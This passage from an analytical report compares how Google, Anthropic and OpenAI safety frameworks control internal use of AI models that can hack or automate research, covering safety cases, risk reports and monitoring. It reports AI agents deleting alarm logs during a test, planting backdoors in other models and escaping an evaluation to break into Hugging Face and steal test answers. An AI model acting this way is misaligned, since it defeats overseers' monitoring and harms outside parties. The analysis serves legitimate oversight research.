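Shah also doubts that promises bind companies, because a company that wants to escape one can rewrite it. Critics complained that the first version of Google's framework never used the word "commit". Shah saw this as a strength because it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do.

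The history of the internal-use rule supports some of this. Google changed which deployments the rule covers after less than seven months, and the new definition is arguably better. A promise to keep reviewing only "large scale" deployments would have preserved the old definition. But flexibility also lets a company narrow a duty when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why a rule had changed, particularly if the company gave no reason. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Shah's preferred remedy is to give outside evaluators enough access to audit a company's practices in detail and let them publish their findings, probably with some redactions. Such auditors could check which internal uses Google had classed as high-risk, but Version 3.1 doesn't require them.

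### A worked example

Suppose Google has an unreleased model and has found that it reaches two thresholds. It gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to reach the cyber level. It also reaches the lower research level, which Google calls "acceleration": Google has used it to develop AI, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. (Some research use must therefore have come before the threshold.)

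Two teams now want to use the model. The security team wants an agent that finds and repairs weaknesses in the company's network, and the research team wants agents that design and run training experiments by themselves. The table shows what version 3.1 requires first, and what it would require if the model had reached only the cyber level.

| Proposed step | Cyber and research levels reached | Only the cyber level reached |
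|---|---|---|
| Security work on the company's network | Safety case and approval | No review |
| Automated AI research | Safety case and approval | No review |
| General release to the public | Safety case and approval | Safety case and approval |
| Further training of the model | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security for the weights |

Once a model has reached both the acceleration and cyber thresholds, Google first considers how to secure its weights. It uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute, and recommends level 3 for the acceleration threshold and "2+" for the cyber threshold. The "2+" level is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The model should therefore have the higher level, 3, although Google may decide that other security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies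 use for similar models.

Each team then needs safeguards suited to its work. The security team might let its agent propose repairs but not install them, and block its access to stored passwords. The research team might prevent its agents from editing the code that scores safety tests, and have a second model read their reasoning and alert a person to anything suspicious. Staff would test whether the agents could get around these safeguards, then report the results in a risk assessment and a safety case. Neither team could start until the governance body had judged the remaining risk acceptable.

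It isn't entirely clear what that body should consider when it reviews the security work. Google asks whether safeguards have sufficiently reduced the added risk of harm "for the T/CCLs the model has reached", which would include the cyber threshold. Yet under the misuse rule, that threshold requires no deployment safeguards inside the company. A sensible reviewer would presumably consider both research and cyber abilities, since a misaligned agent on the company's network is more dangerous if it is good at hacking.

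Without the research level, the recommended security drops from level 3 to 2+, even though the agent is just as good at hacking and has the same access to the same network. Google must still review a public release, but the framework no longer requires a safety case or approval before the security team starts work.

Some protection would remain. Google considers its ordinary background checks and access restrictions enough against insider misuse at this level. If the model also reached the separate threshold for stealth and situational awareness, Google would periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including in high-risk internal deployments. The company can also do more than its framework requires. Shah and Farquhar report that their team and Google's security teams have built monitoring into agents the company uses internally and are still improving its coverage.

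Even so, it is strange that research ability decides whether Google reviews security work. Most likely, Google uses its research thresholds to mark the point at which misalignment becomes severe, whatever job the model is doing. Version 3.1 merged research and misalignment into a single category of risk. It describes the stealth threshold as the level above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise", and the research thresholds as the levels at which misalignment and other risks "may reach a severe scale". A model that can automate research can probably also do serious damage elsewhere, so Google reviews its security work as well.

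That reasoning works as long as research ability and the ability to do harm develop together. They may not, particularly if misalignment and automated research are as distinct as Shah and Farquhar believe. For example, a misaligned model could be excellent at hacking but mediocre at research.

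## What does Anthropic's policy require when AI can automate research?

The rules for staff use in Anthropic's original policy didn't depend on research ability, so the policy would have put some controls on a model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at research. A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic added a research threshold and a duty to explain how it was guarding against its own models. Version 3, which replaced that policy in February 2026, made this duty a recommendation and committed Anthropic mainly to publishing reports.

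### Staff use before the research threshold

Anthropic (2023) grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. Each level had containment measures, which Anthropic needed before it could store a model's weights, and deployment measures, which appear under the heading "Required for internal/external use".

The policy also named the risks that a malicious or compromised employee might misuse a model and that a model might escape by itself while staff were using it.

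Coverage of internal use was uneven. ASL-1, for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, required nothing. At ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its models at the time, most of the measures were for customers, such as published descriptions of each model and ways to report harmful outputs. Anthropic also used a classifier to flag harmful requests, and would consider switching it off only in a few very low-risk cases involving its own personnel. ASL-3 explicitly required "internal usage controls", and Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4.

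A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate itself. Neither test measured research ability. Anthropic therefore required controls on staff as well as customers for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, whereas Google's biology threshold still doesn't require controls on staff. Anthropic's internal-use duties predate its research trigger by about a year.

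Those controls were meant to prevent misuse, though, and the policy included less to stop a model from escaping. Its summary of the ASL-3 containment measures lists protection against theft, secrecy about training methods, and tests for signs of ASL-4.

### The affirmative case

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. According to the changelog, the company feared rapid, unpredictable advances that might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought the threshold might give early warning of automated research in other fields.

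The ASL-3 rules still applied when Anthropic's own staff used a model, but they were less strict. A model open to the public had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, while internal use required a combination of access controls and monitoring.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy split the research threshold in two. A model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It reached the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

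Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case". As Anthropic summarises it, the case had to identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had mitigated them. Anthropic therefore had to give positive reasons for thinking that it had dealt with the danger, whereas a company that only tests for dangerous behaviour can carry on if the tests find nothing. The affirmative case would resemble the safety case that Google asks for, but would cover only misalignment.

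Anthropic's clearest explanation for wanting this argument for research models, but not for models that could help make biological weapons, is in a note on version 2.2 (May 2025). Anthropic wrote the note to explain why its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. For biological weapons, the danger it had in mind was large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's refusals on almost any topic, was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For AI R&D-4, the threats generally "entail AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage", which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

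Anthropic can gather evidence in the biology case by attacking its own filters, but in the research case it has to argue about the model's goals and how much damage the model could do unnoticed.

This fills in much of what Google's footnote leaves out, but it doesn't show that only a model able to automate research could sabotage the company. A model that had reached only the biology threshold might also have misaligned goals, and version 2 didn't require an affirmative case about it.

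Critics raised a different objection in an online discussion in 2025. AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 standard, not ASL-4 as its name suggests, and Anthropic had already adopted ASL-3 because of biological weapons. Crossing the research threshold would therefore require Anthropic to make an argument about misalignment but would add no new protection against misuse. One critic was perhaps even more worried about misuse at that threshold than about misalignment. Another doubted that ASL-3 would be enough for an endless supply of automated researchers. This critic also wanted a lower threshold, set at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, so that Anthropic could practise on weaker models first.

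The objection seems right, because a perfectly obedient model would pass an affirmative case about misaligned goals and still do whatever a malicious user asked. The upper threshold called for stronger security against theft by states, but that security wouldn't stop anyone who already had permission to use the model.

### Sabotage reports without a crossing

Anthropic never announced that a model had crossed AI R&D-4 while version 2 was in force. It wrote arguments about misalignment anyway.

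The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* from autumn 2025, was for practice. It considered whether misaligned actions by the company's models might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. The argument covered internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

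Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that each new model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. For AI R&D-4 this was becoming hard, so when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The first, on Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

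The report on Opus 4.6 is mostly about internal use. Anthropic was using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. The model could, for example, contribute to a catastrophe by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic didn't believe the model had coherent dangerous goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic also relied on internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's behaviour. METR read an unredacted copy and, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

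These reports made the duty depend less on the threshold. The written policy required Anthropic to make an argument only if a model crossed the threshold. After the Opus 4.5 promise, Anthropic had to make one for any clearly stronger model, whether or not it had crossed. Telling that one model is stronger than another is much easier than telling whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The promise also removed an incentive to decide that a model fell just short of the threshold, since Anthropic would have to do the work either way.

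However, this was a promise to write a report, and Anthropic made it outside the policy. Because the report was due whether or not Anthropic declared the threshold crossed, that declaration mattered less.

### What became of the affirmative case in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The person who led the rewrite pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even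 if others did not.

The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do itself in one column and what it recommends to the whole industry in another. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". As of December 2, the latest version Anthropic listed was 3.4, from July 2026.

Anthropic's policy now lists the affirmative case among its recommendations. A developer that crosses the research threshold should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. It should make another about malicious employees. In one respect, Anthropic now recommends a higher standard of proof than before. Analysts should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence, because by this stage AI may have done much of the research behind the risk assessment.

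In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. It could report that it doesn't meet the standard and carry on, but it would also have to say whether it thought the benefits justified the risks.

The company's own plan for automated research has six main parts:

| Anthropic's plan | Status | Progress by October 19, 2026 |
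|---|---|---|
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | Goal | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Assess models' alignment systematically | Goal | Anthropic retired the goal in its current form, but the assessments continue |
| Complete ambitious research projects on security | Goal | First prototypes built |
| Find more weaknesses in its release safeguards than outside testers do | Goal | Achieved |
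| Publish Risk Reports on the work above | Commitment | Due every three to six months |
| Get outside review of those reports | Commitment, under certain conditions | Not yet mandatory |

The first four items are less firm than the rest, although the policy introduces them all with "We will". They come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic does commit to maintaining the roadmap and reporting whether it meets the goals.

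The record-keeping goal would do the most to control internal use. Anthropic wants an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI searches the company's records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The searches would also cover training data and processes that conflict with Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They could catch a research agent that tampered with its successor's training, or an employee who did the same. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises only to be "moving toward" this state.

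Anthropic thought that AI might reach the research threshold as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had already met the threshold. That was seven weeks before the record-keeping was due. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop using its models for research in the meantime, because the records are a goal and not a condition of use.

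The alignment goal lapsed for fairly reasonable causes. Anthropic had checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. The checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped doing them routinely. It also tested its safety arguments on "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether researchers' methods catch it), but less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic still assesses its models and publishes evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. It said in October that it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful, and it had not yet set a replacement.

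Another goal under the research threshold has little to do with internal use. Anthropic built an automated system for breaking the filters that block help with biological weapons. It compared the system with outsiders who had competed for rewards, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. This work should help protect a released model from outsiders, but it does nothing about a research agent inside the company.

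### The 30-day rule

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of certain models that only its staff use. The analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that such a model could pose risks from automated research or high-stakes misalignment that are significantly greater than those of every model it has already analysed publicly.

When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must have a public analysis of the biological and chemical risks as well as the risks from misalignment and automated research. When it only uses the model internally, a greater ability to help with biological weapons doesn't trigger an analysis. Anthropic makes much the same distinction as Google, but applies it to what it must publish rather than what it must approve.

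The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly greater than those of earlier models, not when staff start using it. If engineers get a new model on September 1 and Anthropic makes that determination on October 10, it has until November 9 to publish. By then, the engineers will have been using the model for almost ten weeks. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination.

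Risk Reports cover all the models that Anthropic has released, plus internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research go well beyond those in an earlier report. At a minimum, these internal models must include any that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The reports must also discuss whether decisions to deploy models internally between reports still appear reasonable.

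Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, covered the subject previously addressed in the sabotage reports. Anthropic analysed several routes to sabotage, including research at other AI developers and decisions inside governments, and assessed automated research separately. The report also covered a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often, which is useful because internal models may be less restricted.

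Anthropic can also publish an analysis of a single model between regular reports. It assessed Claude Mythos Preview in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7. Three days later, it corrected its description of the safeguards to clarify that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. This matters for judging internal use because a model might evade a component that testers had not attacked.

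Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered an unreleased model, "Model 2", that outsiders might otherwise not have known about. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) described it as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best released model and reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

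Google's rule is better suited to preventing sabotage, because Google must approve a high-risk internal use before it begins, though it needn't tell the public. Anthropic must tell the public but can do so after the use has begun, so its rule is better suited to preventing a secret lead. Anthropic's practice may be closer to Google's than its policy is, since its August report describes a review before internal deployment. Version 3.4 of the policy makes a senior employee responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, but doesn't set a test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

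### Outside review

A company that reports on its own secret models can leave out the evidence a reader would need. Anthropic therefore commits to a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the employee in charge of the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board) can decide that the public version omits too much.

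The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and gets the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. It doesn't have to wait for the comments before using the model, because its chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy approve the report first.

The trust can also ask for a review in other cases. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic was entitled to remove non-public information from the review, and that METR was entitled to disclose whether its conclusions depended on what Anthropic removed.

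An earlier review shows why this is useful. In February, Anthropic concluded that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion, though METR did not claim that the risk was high.

It isn't clear whether the November finding makes such reviews mandatory. The review rule applies when "a model" crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its finding on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. On a strict reading, no current model has crossed it, so the rule doesn't yet apply. But the plan for the research threshold includes external review and doesn't mention a particular model. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still evaluating what the finding implies.

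### When Anthropic would have to stop

The policy contains two promises to delay development, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

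That leaves out a fairly likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it hasn't promised to. It also admits that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell which situation it is in. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, found little in the roadmap likely to bind the company in an important way. Its author thought the Risk Reports, the duty to maintain a roadmap and the need for senior approval of big advances mattered most.

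Some of Anthropic's newest restrictions on internal use are outside the policy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced several in November 2026. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, Anthropic doesn't first have to decide whether a model has crossed a research threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

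## Why did OpenAI tie internal safeguards to hacking ability?

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. For a model with High AI research ability, it requires only stronger security.

### What a High rating requires

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and pairs each High rating with its own safeguards.

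| High capability in | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

In all three areas, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

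At OpenAI, research ability leads to a severe internal-use duty, but only at the Critical level, which means fully automated research or a lasting fivefold speed-up. The High level is much lower, like giving each researcher an engineer as an assistant. Agents could take over much of OpenAI's research without reaching Critical, and the High rating for self-improvement would not by itself require safeguards against misalignment.

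OpenAI treats the High level of AI self-improvement mainly as a deadline for preparation. By the time its models reach that level, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level.

### Hacking as a threat to every other safeguard

The framework singles out hacking because a model with this ability might bypass the technical safeguards that constrain it, such as monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach). OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce "all other risks".

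Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. The testers rely on a sandbox to stop the model from contacting anyone, on logs to find out what it did, and on test scores to measure its ability. A model that can break out of the sandbox might alter the logs or steal the test answers. The testers would then have little reason to trust the biology results, or the results of any other test run the same way.

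OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model, which OpenAI built for programming, had to break into another machine on a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, then found a key in a log, used the key to get into the system that collected the alarms, deleted them and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this route to exist. The model's task was to attack the network, so this isn't evidence of misalignment, but it does show that a model can use hacking skill to remove the evidence of what it has done.

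The case for tying safeguards to research ability depends on the access a company chooses to give a skilled model. OpenAI's argument for tying them to hacking ability concerns access the company tried to withhold, so it applies whatever job the model has, including jobs unrelated to research.

The weakness of tying safeguards to hacking ability is that an agent with permission to edit training code can plant a flaw there without hacking anything. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex on roughly this kind of task, in which it had to corrupt another model, for example by giving it a hidden backdoor. Its average score, counting the best of ten attempts at each task, was 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and it outperformed human machine-learning practitioners. The tasks were short and run in a sandbox, and Apollo had told the model to carry out the sabotage. Apollo didn't test whether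 the model could hide the sabotage from people who were looking for it.

GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card had also placed that older model below High. On a test of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A duty that depended on High research ability would therefore not have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the model was already better than experts at a simple form of research sabotage. The hacking trigger came closer to applying, because OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity.

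### What would count as a safeguard against misalignment?

OpenAI lists five claims it could make about a model. Each plausible route to severe harm must be blocked by at least one of them.

| Claim | Evidence OpenAI might use |
|---|---|
| The model can't act autonomously | Tests of whether it can carry out long tasks without direction |
| The model has good values | Testers try to provoke deception or other harmful acts |
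| The model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| People and AI monitors would catch harmful acts | Testers train a hostile agent and check that the monitors detect it |
| The model lacks the access it would need | Testers attack the sandbox, or see whether the model can escape a weaker version |

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the attention to internal deployment. The previous version had covered misalignment in one sentence. But he was very concerned about claims that a model has good values or follows instructions, because a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none happened during testing. He thought monitoring and restricted access could be good safeguards, but that the framework gave too little detail about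 them. The framework also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, beyond requiring that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Stein-Perlman also noticed that cybersecurity was the only area that clearly triggered safeguards against misalignment. In a footnote, he tentatively wished that internal use of a model with High self-improvement ability triggered them too. This seems reasonable, because OpenAI's argument about sandboxes is a good reason to include hacking but not a reason to leave out AI research. A company could apply the safeguards when a model reached either threshold.

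In another footnote, he wondered whether the duty for cybersecurity applied only if the model also had "long-range autonomy". This is OpenAI's term for the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause severe harm. Ten months later, OpenAI and its critics were arguing about whether the duty depended on such autonomy.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

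GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, including one on simulated networks, where it passed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's capability was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

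The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI then failed to apply the safeguards against misalignment that the rating required. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

The allegation could have legal consequences because California's Senate Bill 53 had come into force in January. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a violation could cost a company millions of dollars in fines. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write its own safety plan and change it as needed. The California Attorney General's office would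 neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. It admitted the framework was ambiguous and promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions.

The disagreement comes from two columns in one table of the framework. In the risk column, OpenAI says a model might defeat sandboxing and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the safeguards column, it requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, considered the text unambiguous.

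OpenAI's reading is defensible because the safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, and that risk includes autonomy. Stein-Perlman also noted the ambiguity in a footnote well before OpenAI had any reason to rely on it.

The evidence that the model lacked autonomy was weaker. OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy, so it relied on substitutes, such as a test of command-line work, and on its own experts' judgement. Its system card also described the hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

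OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it didn't take the same precaution with autonomy, which it was less able to measure.

The choice of reading mattered because, if the duty applied, OpenAI had to put its case in a Safeguards Report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders that recommends whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could still have argued there that the model wasn't autonomous, but it would have needed better tests. It couldn't have relied on its monitoring of internal use of such models. That monitoring had been running for five months, but only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

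On OpenAI's reading, hacking is also less special than it appears in the table of duties. OpenAI's framework includes a separate proposal for a misalignment report on any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any of the three areas, including self-improvement. OpenAI lists this only as a "potential response" because it did not yet consider its understanding of long-range autonomy mature enough to set a firm threshold.

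### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model took part. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then stole the answers to the test they were taking.

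The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. They got past the controls around a test and made its results meaningless, which is close to the danger OpenAI had given as its reason for the hacking trigger.

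The incident revived the February dispute. The agents had reportedly worked on their own for days, and OpenAI already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. Both conditions for the safeguards now seemed to be met, even on OpenAI's reading of its framework, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI added that it had mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored all the other runs in which a model used tools.

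The agents escaped during an evaluation, but the framework required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". About 1,200 agents is a large scale by most standards, but a company could reasonably say that testing a model isn't deploying it. OpenAI had identified the right ability, hacking, but applied the duty to too few activities. A trigger based on AI research ability would have had the same gap if it covered only deployment.

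OpenAI may have protected its customers better than it protected itself from its own tests. It later tested the safeguards its products had at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it.

Critics also asked whether OpenAI should already have halted development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Johnston agreed, but told Nolan that the wording was open to dispute, since the flaws used in the attack might not cover "all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer the question at the time. It later described a different model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical,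 so it evidently had not given the unreleased model that rating.

### Astra and the training pause

OpenAI first slowed its work because of the Hugging Face incident. It immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then resumed them one by one as it judged them safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

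OpenAI had a second reason in early August, when Astra, which had not been involved in the incident, did so well on hacking evaluations that the company could not rule out a Critical capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company was pausing all internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking ability.

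In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they flag a concern, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

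That could leave an agent running for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble. This is far better than no monitoring, but a fast agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so OpenAI still depends on the sandbox to contain it.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever anyone runs the model with tools. The first rule depends on a model's general capability and the second on its hacking ability. Both cover evaluations, which closes the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

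The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. If a group of agents needs 1,000 chips, monitoring them takes about 200 more, or a sixth of the new total. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", but OpenAI's figure applies only to the work it monitors, and the share varies a good deal between types of work. That is still a lot of compute for a company that is short of chips, and it gives some idea of how much an internal-use duty can require when a company applies it to training as well as deployment.

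### Did OpenAI halt development?

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

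The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls but held back its largest reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of the model. It restarted that run on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

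Whether this complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI specified its safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the August measures were the required specification, and that it continued only work that already met them. But it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it hadn't done so. Outsiders therefore had no published Critical standard to check the measures against.

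OpenAI now considers two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm through hacking: a malicious person might use it, or the model might take unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release. This goes further than the duty attached to a High rating, which covers only large-scale internal deployment.

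To check for the second danger, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though Stein-Perlman's objection still applies, since a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI kept its monitoring in place as a second layer of defence.

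OpenAI (2026) released the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September.

### The missing successor

OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so Version 2 still contains the ambiguous wording about autonomy that the company promised in February to clarify.

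The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document from May 2026, covers loss of control as well as hacking and weapons. It doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said at the time remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's more recent proposals depend less on a model's hacking ability. On September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. That rule would apply to a model in training even if it had not reached a High rating for hacking or AI research.

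## Which internal risks does a research trigger leave out?

OpenAI's agents used hacking skill to break into Hugging Face, so a duty triggered by research ability could easily have missed them. Google still has no equivalent internal-use duty for hacking or biology, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An employee or a misaligned model could exploit these gaps.

### The case for leaving biology and hacking out

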